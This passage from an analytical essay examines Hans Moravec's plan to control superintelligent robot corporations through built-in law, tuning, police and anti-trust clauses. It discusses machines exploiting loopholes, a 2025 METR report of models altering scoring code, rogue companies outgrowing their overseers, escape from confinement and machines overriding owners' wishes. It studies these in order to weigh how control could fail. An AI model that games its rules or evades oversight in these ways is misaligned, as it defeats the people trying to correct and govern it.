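Moravec proposed building the law into the company's goals. He modelled the mind of a robot corporation on that of a fourth-generation robot. Immensely powerful modules would reason, simulate and plan, while much simpler conditioning modules would rate the possible outcomes as good or bad. The company would pursue the plans with the best ratings. For what he called "super-rational systems", he suggested using axioms instead, basic statements from which the machine would deduce its preferences. In either case, people would shape the character of the whole company by choosing its conditioning or its axioms.

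This arrangement suits a machine that keeps getting cleverer, because engineers could replace the planning modules with better ones every year and leave the conditioning modules unchanged. People would also be more likely to understand a short list of the company's likes and dislikes than its plans.

The modules would respond to plans as well as actions, as they do when a third-generation robot rehearses a task. Moravec told Platt that when such a robot says it doesn't like bumping into things, it means that it gets an internal negative signal whenever it hits something "or imagines a collision". A robot corporation would get the same kind of signal while still considering a fraud. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec added that a robot's conditioning system might eventually censor an entire program that kept giving bad results. Similarly, a company would give up a whole line of business.

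As for the contents, Moravec wanted an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had devised for his stories. Roger Clarke quotes Asimov's recollection that robot stories had a stock plot, in which people built robots and the robots destroyed their creators. The word "robot" itself comes from a play with this plot, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and derives from a Czech word for forced labour. Asimov's laws, which first appeared together in a story of 1942, were meant for robots that would not rebel. In brief, they are:

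1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

Moravec's version of Asimov's laws would be far longer. He suggested including "perhaps the entire body of corporate law", with provisions on human rights and anti-trust. Asimov's second law makes a robot obey whoever gives it an order, but Moravec's companies would obey laws that people could change only by voting, so a customer could not order a company to stop paying tax.

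The two sets of laws also settle conflicts differently. Asimov ranked his laws, so the smallest breach of the first counts for more than any breach of the second. Moravec wanted his to have "appropriate relative weightings". In *The Universal Robot*, he had used "weight" for the number that made a kitchen robot prefer one hand to the other, and each corporate law would have a number too. Suppose a power company has promised electricity to a factory and a nearby hospital suddenly needs it. If the penalty is 3 points for breaking a contract and 50 for leaving patients in danger, the company will break the contract.

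A strict ranking would give the same answer in this case, but it handles small risks badly. A company that obeyed Asimov's first law to the letter could hardly run a railway, because sooner or later a train will hurt somebody. Weights allow the company to accept a tiny risk for a large benefit, as human law does, but somebody has to decide how many points to assign to a human injury.

### A company chooses how to pay its tax

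Moravec gave no numbers for this, so the following example uses invented ones to show how built-in law could work and how it could go wrong. A robot corporation has three ways to handle its tax return. It scores each by taking the benefit to the company and subtracting any penalty for breaking a built-in law, then picks the option with the highest score.

| Option | Benefit | Score at first | Score after a new clause |
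|---|---|---|---|
| File honestly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evade the tax | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Use a loophole that no law names | 8 | 8 | −2 |

Evasion would bring in the most, but the 10-point penalty for a breach reduces its total to −1. If honest filing and evasion were the only options, the company would file honestly without anyone forcing it to.

A built-in penalty is more reliable than a fine because the modules that impose it have direct access to the company's plans, so it applies every time. Suppose the same company had no built-in law and faced a fine of 10, and inspectors caught three evaders in every ten. The fine would cost 3 on average and evasion would be worth 6, so the company would evade.

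The loophole avoids this protection because no law mentions it, so it earns 8 with no penalty. The company chooses it over honest filing, even though the public loses almost as much tax as it would through evasion. This is what Moravec meant when he wrote that robot corporations would have "no desire to cheat" but might find "creative interpretations" of the laws. The company follows its motives exactly, and the fault is in the list of penalties, which omits the loophole.

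Moravec's account of how machines plan suggests that such loopholes would turn up often. In *The Age of Robots*, he described Shakey, a mobile robot built by the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. Its reasoning program expressed the robot's situation and abilities as sentences of logic, and worked out how to reach a goal by proving a theorem. Computers were then so slow that Shakey could only manoeuvre around a few blocks. But Moravec thought the idea was sound, and that with enough time and memory such a program would find a solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required", if one existed. He had in mind future programs that would plan the assembly of robots, but a program that could do this would be just as thorough with a tax code.

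Moravec's remedy was a period of tuning, in which people would adjust the laws until companies followed the laws' intended spirit. In the example, the drafters notice the loophole and add a clause that names it. The penalty of 10 now applies, which lowers the loophole to −2 and makes honest filing the better option.

One clause may not be enough. If another unnamed loophole scores 7, the company will switch to it, and the drafters will have to add another clause. They are finished only when every option that scores more than 5 is acceptable to the public. The penalty can also become too small. If a change in the economy raised the benefit of evasion from 9 to 16, evasion would score 6 and the company would turn to fraud, even though its laws had not changed.

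Drafters can also word the new clause so loosely that it covers honest filing, because an honest return also claims deductions. Honest filing would then drop to −5 and the loophole to −2, while evasion would stay at −1. A clause meant to prevent tax avoidance would therefore lead the company to choose evasion, which is tax fraud.

Moravec wrote in 1993 that a second-generation robot's conditioning modules would interact with each other, the robot's other programs and its surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". He wanted factories to test sets of modules in simulation first, because trying out every set in real robots would be slow, and some robots would damage themselves or endanger the testers.

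Moravec did not say whether people could tune a company in the same way. To do so, they would need to simulate an economy, with customers, competitors and tax officials, and see what the company did in it. He expected automated research to produce better models of the social world, but the companies would do that research. Lawmakers might therefore have to test their laws on models made by the companies they were trying to control.

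Moravec told Platt that every age has an activity that attracts its best minds, and that for the 21st century it would be "crafting the laws, and their implementation". He said this immediately after agreeing with Platt that the system was unstable. Elon University recorded the remark in its database as a prediction.

If the tuning succeeded, Moravec expected companies to be "happy to die to ensure their legality". In his plan companies have no right to life, so they are safe only if they accept their own death, for instance when they can pay their taxes only by going bankrupt. Asimov's third law similarly lets a robot protect itself only when the other two laws permit it.

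### Outlaws, giants and dangerous customers

Tuning is a remedy for companies that exploit loopholes in the law. Moravec also expected an occasional rogue, a robot or company with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". An accident, an unforeseen interaction between its parts, or a malicious person might produce one. When Platt asked him whether companies would exploit loopholes and cheat on their taxes, Moravec talked about rogues caused by malfunctions. But a company that uses a loophole is working as designed, so the remedy for rogues would not stop it.

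Moravec's remedy for outlaw companies was the police clause, a built-in law that makes lawful companies act together against them. The lawful companies would first refuse to deal with the outlaw, which could work if it buys its energy, materials or repairs from others. If that failed, they would use force. People could hardly do this themselves, because the outlaw would be far more intelligent than they are.

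A police clause makes every company that has one want to suppress outlaws, whether or not it gets paid. Without the clause, voters could still hire companies to punish an offender, but fighting a rogue is expensive, and each company would prefer to leave it to its competitors. If they all did so, nobody would act. Companies with the clause could also respond at once, without waiting for an electorate to notice the danger and agree on a price.

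The companies that police a rogue one need to be stronger than it is, which is one reason Moravec also wanted anti-trust clauses. These would limit collusion and make overgrown companies divide into competing ones. If one of ten equally large companies goes rogue, the other nine have nine times its resources, but a rogue company that controls 60 per cent of the world's industry is stronger than all the others combined. Moravec's concern was safety, rather than the high prices that usually lead governments to break up monopolies. He wanted many companies of different kinds, so that a fault in one would be less likely to affect them all.

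The police clause requires companies to act together against outlaws, but the anti-trust clause discourages them from acting together. The drafters would have to define "outlaw" precisely enough that companies could unite against a real one but could not gang up on an honest competitor by calling it one. Moravec left the definition open, which would give companies an obvious opportunity to interpret it in their own favor.

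Moravec also expected people, alone or in groups, to cause trouble occasionally, even in a richer and calmer world. With only their own strength, they could do little harm. Robots would serve as sleepless guards, fearless bodyguards, and detectives that foresaw crimes. If somebody did die, robot physicians might reconstruct the victim from fragments or a digital recording.

A robot company whose built-in laws forbade it to hurt anyone might still sell a weapon to a person who intended to hurt someone and had no such laws. Moravec therefore wanted clauses limiting "the powers they can sell to people". Customer demand, which helps keep companies useful to people, would put considerable pressure on these clauses. Companies would be competing to invent things for increasingly jaded customers, some of whom would surely want something dangerous.

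The most dangerous product would be one that upgraded the customers themselves. Moravec pointed out that corporate law does not bind biological humans, so a person transformed into a robot that could keep extending itself could become a serious threat. Joy found the same warning in *Robot*, about a person turned into "an unbounded superintelligent robot". People who stayed on Earth could therefore improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan only within broad human limits. Those who wanted more would have to use the escape clause and leave Earth.

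The last danger on Moravec's list comes from companies leaving Earth. He expected voters to impose high taxes on large and dangerous facilities, which would push them off the planet. Some of the beings and companies working in the solar system might one day threaten Earth, and built-in law would restrain companies less there as they altered themselves without human voters. Moravec suggested widening the police clauses into a planetary defence, in which lawful companies would protect Earth against attackers from space as they did against outlaws at home.

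### Machines that enjoy serving

All these controls depend on engineers being able to build machines that are far more intelligent than people but still content to work for them. Moravec was confident that engineers could do this. He expected some debate but thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage without a vote.

Moravec argues that robots would not have to be coerced as human slaves are. People inherit needs and motives that conflict with slavery, so keeping them enslaved takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance. A robot's makers decide what it wants, instead of it inheriting such motives, and they can build it to enjoy its role. Unlike the robots in Čapek's play, a robot built this way would have nothing to rebel against.

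Moravec gave two examples from nature, the worker castes of social insects and the self-sacrificing mothers of all species. Most worker ants never breed. They spend their lives feeding the queen's offspring and may die defending the nest. An octopus mother stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies soon after they hatch. These animals serve without being threatened, because evolution has given them motives that benefit others at great cost to themselves.

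The examples show that willing service is possible, but not that it is easy to design. Natural selection favours the help that ants and mothers give because it goes mostly to close relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Engineers would not need any kinship between robots and people, but they would have to get the motives right on purpose, while evolution had millions of generations in which to discard failures. Honeybee workers also sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat most of them, so a beehive combines willing service with policing, much as Moravec's plan does.

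Human mothers support Moravec's argument better than ants do, because a mother can think about whether her sacrifices are worthwhile and usually goes on making them. An ant's loyalty is weak evidence of what a superior intelligence would do, since an ant cannot reconsider its place in the colony.

A robot that cares about people in this way might not always do as they ask. Moravec told Platt that people would be able to buy a robot with "nothing but your best interests at heart", because its makers had programmed it that way. Its more intelligent successor would explain to its owners why they shouldn't do something they wanted to do, and it would do this "because it loves you". A mother explains things to a small child in the same way, but she usually makes the decision.

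Moravec's other comparison reverses the roles, with grown children caring for elderly parents, and he wrote only that "some" children "can be convinced" to do it. That is a much weaker basis for a pension, because natural selection has done far less to make grown children look after their parents than to make mothers look after their young.

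## Could laws and voters keep control of superior machines?

Moravec's safeguards depend on machines continuing to want to obey even when they would gain by disobeying. Platt doubted that they would. He pointed out that the companies' programming would make them compete as well as follow the law. Hard competition gives a company reason to look for gaps in its instructions, as businesses already do with federal regulations. When Moravec proposed police clauses and anti-trust clauses, Platt objected that these were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable.

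Moravec agreed that the arrangement "is unstable". He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that crafting the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

A second set of rules is a reasonable idea. Airliners have several hydraulic systems because any of them can fail. But a backup helps only if it fails for different reasons than the thing it backs up. Suppose ten equally large companies each have a 1 per cent chance of going rogue in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that six or more go rogue in the same year, and so outweigh the rest, is about two in ten billion. Suppose instead that all ten contain the same clause, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year and makes every company go rogue when it fails. The chance of getting through a century without such a failure is 37 per cent.

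Moravec's plan is closer to the second case. He wanted many different companies but the same body of law inside all of them, so a loophole open to one would be open to all. The companies meant to police an offender would be using the loophole themselves. Separate teams could draft different laws for different groups of companies, which would make a shared fault less likely, but then the groups might disagree about which companies were outlaws.

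### The letter of the law and its purpose

In many of Asimov's plots, robots obey the Three Laws with results nobody intended. Clarke treats the stories as thought experiments about whether a set of rules could reliably control a real machine.

Real machines now do something similar. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that leading models given programming tasks sometimes altered the code that timed or scored their work, so they met the stated target without doing the job. When the testers asked afterwards, a model could say that its user would not have wanted this.

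That last detail is a problem for Moravec's period of tuning. Clearer wording will help if a company has misunderstood the purpose of a law, but if the company understands the purpose and disregards it, better drafting can only close one loophole at a time. A reader made much the same objection to *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, an essay that proposed using law to teach AI what people value. The reader wrote that getting a machine to understand what humans want was not the lethal difficulty, and that by default the machine was very unlikely to care.

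Moravec's conditioning modules are meant to make a company respect the law's purpose, but they are far simpler than the modules that plan. They can penalise only what they recognise, so the more capable reasoning modules might find profitable plans that violate that purpose without being penalised. Engineers could use the reasoning modules to judge whether a plan respects the law's purpose, but safety would then depend on the part of the machine that people understand least.

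### Competition with less restricted machines

Even a perfect set of laws might not survive competition. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that people competing with each other would therefore favour the more dangerous models. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the essay at a NASA symposium three months before Moravec finished *The Age of Robots*. Moravec kept a copy of the essay on his own web pages.

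Vinge gave no reason for thinking that rules reduce ability. A ban on fraud, for example, does not make an accountant worse at arithmetic. Moravec's design could avoid the problem by putting the laws in the conditioning modules, so that the reasoning modules could be as powerful as any other company's. A lawful company would lose income, because it pays its taxes and forgoes profit from crime.

How much this matters depends on how much faster an outlaw can grow. Suppose an outlaw starts at a hundredth of the combined size of the lawful companies, which grow by 10 per cent a year. It would need about 256 years to catch up if it grew by 12 per cent a year, and 53 years if it grew by 20 per cent. Either way, the lawful companies would have decades to notice it and act on their police clauses. But Vinge expected progress to speed up so much once machines passed human intelligence that drastic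 changes would take only months or even days. An outlaw that doubled in size every month, while the lawful companies stayed the same size, would overtake them within seven months.

Police clauses also work better against a company than against a country. A government could attract companies by requiring weaker built-in laws, just as it could by lowering taxes, and it would have its own courts and army. Vinge thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it would just ensure that someone else got it first. The international body Moravec suggested for collecting taxes would therefore have to set minimum standards for built-in law too, and each member would have a reason to relax them.

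Customers could counter competitive pressure by refusing to deal with unsafe machines. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was "some credible means of making them safe". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that people have adopted the agents anyway. This supports Vinge's view of how competition works.

Vinge also argued that locking a superhuman machine away would not work, although the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler thought it possible. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years to think, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the masters.

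The argument that fast machines would escape human control does not apply directly to Moravec's plan, because his companies would want to obey. But their speed would make it harder to keep adjusting the laws that govern them. If a legislature met once a year to close loopholes, a company that thought a million times faster than people would have a million years of its own time between sessions. Moravec expected the means of control to improve along with the machines, but any means fast enough to keep up would also have to be machines.

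Vinge imagined that, at best, superhuman beings would treat unaltered people well and might give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Moravec wanted people to actually be the masters, at least while they stayed on Earth and the arrangement lasted.

### If the laws are all there is

Joy was a programmer who had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he had learned from experience that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". This concern is fundamental to Moravec's plan, because built-in law is software and the outside controls partly rely on it.

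Programmers write some very reliable software, including programs that help fly airliners, by testing it and studying what went wrong after each accident. Joy thought mistakes with robots would be harder to recover from because a robot, unlike a bomb that explodes once, could copy itself and quickly get out of control. A bad enough accident might leave nobody able to study it.

Drexler had proposed a shield against dangerous self-copying machines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy also objected that this shield might develop autoimmune problems and attack what it was meant to protect, and he thought shields against robots would raise similar difficulties. His objection bears on the police clauses because lawful companies that hunt for outlaws are the same kind of immune system.

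False alarms could be common even with good detectors. If one of a thousand companies were rogue, a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would probably catch it, but would also accuse about ten honest companies. Roughly ten of every eleven accused companies would therefore be innocent. In Moravec's plan, lawful companies would withhold their services before using force, which would give a wrongly accused company some time to clear its name, provided the others did not bankrupt it first.

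Joy also quoted a long passage about dependence on machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's killings criminally insane, but the passage troubled him and he saw some merit in its reasoning. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines would decide better. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

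If this is right, voters could not carry out their threat to dissolve a robot corporation that feeds them. Moravec's anti-trust clauses partly solve this problem, because voters could dissolve one of several food suppliers and still eat. But if there were a loophole in the suppliers' common law, all of them would exploit it, and voters could not dissolve them all.

Joy concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made after realising that others could easily copy what had taken enormous effort to create. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed. He admitted that robotics would be harder to give up because it was mainly commercial, so inspectors would have to look into companies' secrets,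 which would cause strong resistance.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, called relinquishment unrealistic. Five years earlier, Moravec had rejected the more drastic idea of reversing the evolution of technology, telling Platt that "Most of us would starve." That is a good argument against going back to farming by hand, but it doesn't apply to Joy's proposal to stop particular lines of research, because the food supply doesn't depend on superintelligent robots that do not exist yet.

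Moravec also told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He thought progress happened to people in the way natural evolution did. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that the best minds of the century would shape the machines by writing their laws. Both views can hold if people are unable to stop the development of robots but can still influence what kind are built. Many competing builders might, for example, accept common rules about what goes into their robots. But the fear of falling behind a rival is what makes development so hard to stop, and Vinge expected that same fear to lead builders to remove the rules.

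### Voters who can be steered

Even if the laws work and every company obeys them, voters still have to decide what the laws say. Those voters are also the customers whom companies would study, nudge and redirect "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec made that remark about selling, but a company that can sell anything to anyone could presumably also persuade voters to cut taxes.

A company that has learned not to evade its taxes might still have every reason to persuade voters to lower them, since it would gain without breaking any law. If voters supported a high tax by 55 to 45, companies would have to change the minds of just over one supporter in eleven to reverse the majority. They would not need to conspire, because each would benefit from the same result.

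Lawmakers could forbid companies to campaign, but they would find it harder to stop companies from influencing opinion in other ways, because Moravec expected companies to provide people's playmates, personal works of art and answers to every question. A law that prevented all of these from affecting a vote would close down much of the economy he described.

It is hard to persuade people to give up a pension, which counts in Moravec's favour. Everyone would receive one, hardly anyone would have wages to live on instead, and American politicians have long found Social Security dangerous to cut. Persuasion would probably work better on details that few people follow, such as the formula for raising payments when prices rise. A small change to that formula could halve the pension's purchasing power over a generation without a vote on a cut of that size.

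Votes may also lose their force without any manipulation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence large institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Their account of the economy begins with the example of buying coffee. Customers can reliably buy a cup because many people earn a living by supplying it, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work too. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI replaced workers, money would by default stop flowing to them, and the economy would have less reason to produce what people want.

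Governments have similarly depended on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens. Vinge had already passed on Drexler's grim speculation that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

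Under Moravec's plan, people would keep explicit controls, such as voting and shopping, but lose the implicit ones, because nothing would depend on their work. The worst case in *Gradual Disempowerment* is close to the one in *Robot*, in which machines price people out of the necessities of life. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which people stay rich, perhaps on a basic income, while machines make nearly all the decisions and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to human needs. They consider this an enormous loss, whereas Moravec would have seen much of it as a successful retirement.

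Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people because they need them. Moravec can reply that built-in laws would give companies a motive to serve people that doesn't depend on needing them. A company built to want to pay its taxes would keep paying even after the recipients became useless to it. This is an advantage over relying on an ordinary company's self-interest.

Moravec gave companies a motive to obey the law but said little about governments. A perfectly law-abiding company would carry out a law that abolished the pension as faithfully as one that doubled it. Moravec listed policy making among the jobs that computers would take over, so machines would presumably draft the laws and advise the politicians, but he did not describe any laws built into those machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, and their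 warning applies fully to this part of his plan.

Oil states give some idea of what might happen. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, compares a future state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the governments do not need them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Moravec had chosen Saudi Arabia as an example of widely shared wealth. The Gulf monarchies instead suggest that a population can keep its income but lose the means of defending it, since they have paid their citizens well while giving them little say in government.

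*Position* recommends passing taxes on automation before governments lose their incentive to do so. Moravec expected the pension to spread from older to younger people as they lost their jobs, so the youngest would need new laws just when workers had the least power left. A country could avoid this by granting everyone the pension in advance, perhaps in its constitution, and letting the amount rise as the robot industries grew.

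*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for combining people's loss of power with uninterrupted technological progress. Moravec's forecast does the same. Chip factories and power stations need orderly societies, at least until robots can run everything. A serious decay of governments and markets might therefore halt the machines before they displaced everyone, and would probably halt the pension too.

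### Servants without a vote

Even if people could keep control of the machines, doing so could still be morally wrong. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec called the condition of his machines "disenfranchised bondage". Platt's article adds that people would be like slave owners whose servants never complain. That comparison is Platt's own, although Elon University includes it in its summary of Moravec's prediction.

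Moravec's defence was that the robots would enjoy their work. This answers the objection that slavery makes slaves miserable, but many people would also object to owning a contented slave. In one of Douglas Adams's comic novels, a restaurant offers its guests an animal bred to want to be eaten and able to say so. One guest is appalled. Another, whose reasoning is in effect Moravec's, thinks this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

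The position has some merit, because conditioning a free person to love servitude destroys wishes that the person already had, whereas a new robot has no earlier wishes to lose. Yet the same reasoning would allow a laboratory to breed docile human beings, and few people would accept that. While arguing that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, Vinge imagined some future minds as very humanlike but with a single-minded dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

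If robots have no experiences, their servitude harms nobody. *The Machine Question*, the proceedings of a symposium on machines and morality, examines what kind of moral claim an intelligent machine might have and on what grounds. Moravec could not easily deny his robots such a claim, because he held that if a machine says it is conscious and seems conscious, nobody can prove that it isn't. By that standard, the negative signals that keep a company law-abiding might cause pain, and a lawmaker who raised a penalty from 10 points to 50 could be making a forbidden thought five times as painful.

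Moravec also told Platt that robots would be "a continuation of us", and no more a threat of extinction than a new generation of children. But people do not generally admire parents who raise their children to serve them for life and die gladly when the law requires it. If the machines are only equipment, there is nothing wrong with making them serve, but there is much less reason to welcome them as heirs. Moravec wanted them to be equipment during humanity's retirement and to become its heirs afterwards.

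Even if robots' interests count, there is a good practical reason to deny them the vote, because a company that can copy robot minds could create a majority of voters overnight. Lawmakers could still protect robots in other ways, such as limiting how severe their conditioning may be or giving them a representative who can go to court for them, though Moravec's 1993 essay proposes neither.

### Later arguments for law

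The economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's hardware forecasts in 1998, later argued strongly for relying on law. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) begins with his students, most of whom wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. It then describes a workshop of two dozen experts who accepted capable robots but thought it very important that they have the right values, a concern that also drives the Friendly AI proposals. Hanson thought both groups overlooked the more important issue.

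He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would look for people they liked, low prices and protection from theft, and would hardly bother with surveys of the inhabitants' values. Humanity would be in the same position once robots far surpassed people. If the robots kept the peace among themselves and with humans under the same law, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, if not central, place to watch events from.

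Hanson and Moravec agree that people will retire, that robots should be as capable as possible and that law matters more than suppressing robots. They disagree about why robots would obey. In Moravec's plan, robot companies obey because people have designed their motives. Hanson's robots may want almost anything, but they obey because a shared law lets them trade and settle disputes without violence. Hanson worried that very unhappy robots might revolt, a danger Moravec hoped to remove by making servitude enjoyable. To support retired people, Moravec would tax the machines, while Hanson relies on property that people already own.

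A legal system can keep the peace among powerful groups while excluding weaker ones, which weakens Hanson's argument. Slave-owning societies had elaborate property law that protected the owners. Robots could likewise honour every contract with one another and still agree to stop recognising human titles to land. Hanson's argument is strongest where taking people's property would endanger the robots' own property.

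His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes a world where this is more likely. Its machines are ems, emulations of particular human brains, and ordinary people live in retirement on their investments. Hanson estimated on the Jim Rutt Show podcast that an em economy would double roughly every month and that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. An em would therefore live through about a century in a month, and then need to retire. If retired ems also live on savings, a law that let workers seize retirees' savings would threaten every working em within weeks.

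Anyone who owned part of such an economy would benefit, because savings that grew at the same rate would multiply about four thousand times in a year. People with no savings would still have none. Moravec's plan is better in this respect because everyone would receive a pension.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues defend obedience by design, as Moravec did, but for AI agents that work for people. They propose that such an agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person it works for. They draw on the old law of agency, which assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from crimes by having somebody else commit them.

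O'Keefe's proposal that agents refuse illegal orders from a human employer matches Moravec's clauses against selling dangerous powers to customers. Most of Moravec's laws, though, are meant to restrain a robot corporation's own pursuit of profit, and such a corporation has no real employer. An agent that had learned only to refuse illegal orders could still break the law on its own initiative.

Both proposals need laws that fit the machines. Moravec thought people might install all of corporate law, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people and their organisations may be inadequate. An act that is harmless when a person does it can be damaging when an AI system does it at superhuman speed or on a vast scale. For instance, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on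 intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. The paper lists obedience to both the letter and the spirit of the law as an open problem, more than thirty years after Moravec allowed a period of tuning for it.

A third group of defenders would give the machines more rights. In the 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that if AI systems had goals different from ours, each side would have reason to attack first. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, both sides could gain from trade and would have something to lose in a fight.

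The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the outcome for a machine depends on what it does and what people do. The outcomes for people are the mirror image.

| What the machine does | If people keep the peace | If people attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, with no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace and trades | 5 | 0 |
| Attacks | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, the machine and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1. With trade, the machine prefers peace as long as it expects people to keep the peace too. It would still attack if it expected an attack, so the rights help only if each side believes the other will honour them.

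Moravec's plan already includes much of what Salib and Goldstein propose. His robot corporations can own property and make contracts. They cannot vote, but Salib and Goldstein do not ask for that either. Salib and Goldstein want these rights so that peace is worthwhile for machines whose motives people have failed to control, whereas Moravec carried them over from existing company law and relied on controlling the motives.

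The two approaches are hard to combine once people retire. A machine gains from trade only if people have something to offer, and Moravec's pensioners would mostly be spending money that the machines had paid in tax. The tax also reduces what the machine gains from peace. If the tax takes more than 1 of the 5 in the table, the machine again does better by attacking. A machine with well-designed built-in laws would pay anyway, but one with its own goals would pay only enough for a modest pension.

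## Who were the Exes, and why would they leave Earth?

Moravec expected some machines to acquire goals of their own, but to live in space. In *The Age of Robots*, he coined the word "Ex" for a being that had left both Earth and human law behind. An Ex-human is a person who has used the escape clause to become a machine of unlimited ability. An Ex-company is a robot corporation's space division that has run itself since its parent company on Earth failed.

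Reviewers of Moravec's second book focused mainly on the Exes that had once been human. Easton (1999), in his *Analog* column, *The Reference Library*, described Exes as robots animated by transferred human minds, and Booklist (1998) explained the word as "ex-humans" who design and build themselves. The Exes that had once been companies are at least as important to the plan, because they would become free without anyone deciding to free them.

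An Ex would not have to look like a person or a factory. Blair, who read Moravec's 1993 draft, reported bodies like giant robotic bushes. The Futurist, drawing on the published book, described such a robot as a metre-long stem that branches twenty-five times and ends in a trillion fingers. Each finger is a thousand atoms long and can make roughly a million movements a second. (The number of fingers fits if every branch splits into three.) Other robots might spread across a home base and a fleet of spaceships, with one program directing them all.

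### Why not ban transformation, or allow it everywhere?

Moravec thought people would have good reasons to become machines. He complained to Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", since people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He added that sooner or later a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun would bring a disaster that people could not survive in their present form. The publisher's description of Moravec's second book gives immortality as the motive, while Easton mentions boredom with an idle life. At a symposium in 2000, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec suggested that people could evade engineered diseases by becoming non-biological.

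People would have so many motives to transform themselves that a ban would have to stop a lot of determined people. Moravec predicted that some would do it in secret, by one of "many subtle routes". He thought there could be "very ugly confrontations" when others found out, by which time the offender might be much more powerful than the police.

*Bodies, Robots, Minds* describes one subtle route from human to machine. Moravec imagined people wearing a harness that let them see, hear and feel through a distant robot. As their own senses faded with age, they would turn up the signal, as people do with a hearing aid. Later they would connect the machine directly to their nerves, and eventually they could lose the body and keep only the brain, alive in a vat. As parts of the brain began to fail, electronic parts would replace them one at a time until nothing biological remained. Each step looks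 like medical treatment, so a law against becoming a machine would have to deny one of them to a patient.

He also rejected complete freedom. Transformed people, whom no built-in law would restrain, might "routinely trample the planet", whether they meant to or not.

Moravec's compromise was an escape clause. Anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human being, and with it the protection of the corporate police, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, the person would get a severance payment large enough to set up "a comfortable space homestead" and absolute freedom there, with no further help or interference from home.

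Voters might accept the severance payment because emigrants stop drawing a pension. If a pension costs 6 a year and the payment is 60, the savings match the payment after ten years, and people who expect to live for centuries would otherwise collect far more. Secret transformation would also become less attractive, because anyone who only wanted a greater mind or a longer life could have it openly. The clause would appeal less to somebody who wants power over other people on Earth, but it would still help the police, who could assume that a person caught transforming in secret had a reason for not leaving.

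Moravec thought voters might also allow "a small hedging of bets". An emigrant could leave one copy on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying, while a bolder edition went into space. The copy would presumably draw the pension, so the public would pay for both editions and save nothing. The modification is also troubling. The traveller would get what the original person wanted, but the copy would be content on Earth only because technicians had removed its wish to leave.

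### How a company becomes an Ex

Companies would go into space to escape Earth's taxes on dangerous facilities and to find room for the huge research projects that competition for demanding customers would force on them. In remote space, Moravec wrote, a company could cheaply build very large structures, use enormous amounts of energy, and keep dangerous organisms and nanotechnology isolated. He noted that a sunlit vacuum, though deadly to living things, suits machines, optics and electronics. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and use the material and sunlight there to grow to almost any size. He thought the Moon might be off limits, especially to companies that would change its appearance, but the solar system has thousands of asteroids that nobody would mind losing.

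The division would send its designs home and receive reports on how they sold. Platt adds that the division might encrypt its results and that factories in space could drop finished products to Earth. As long as the parent company survives, the division still has a business on Earth and obeys the laws that govern it.

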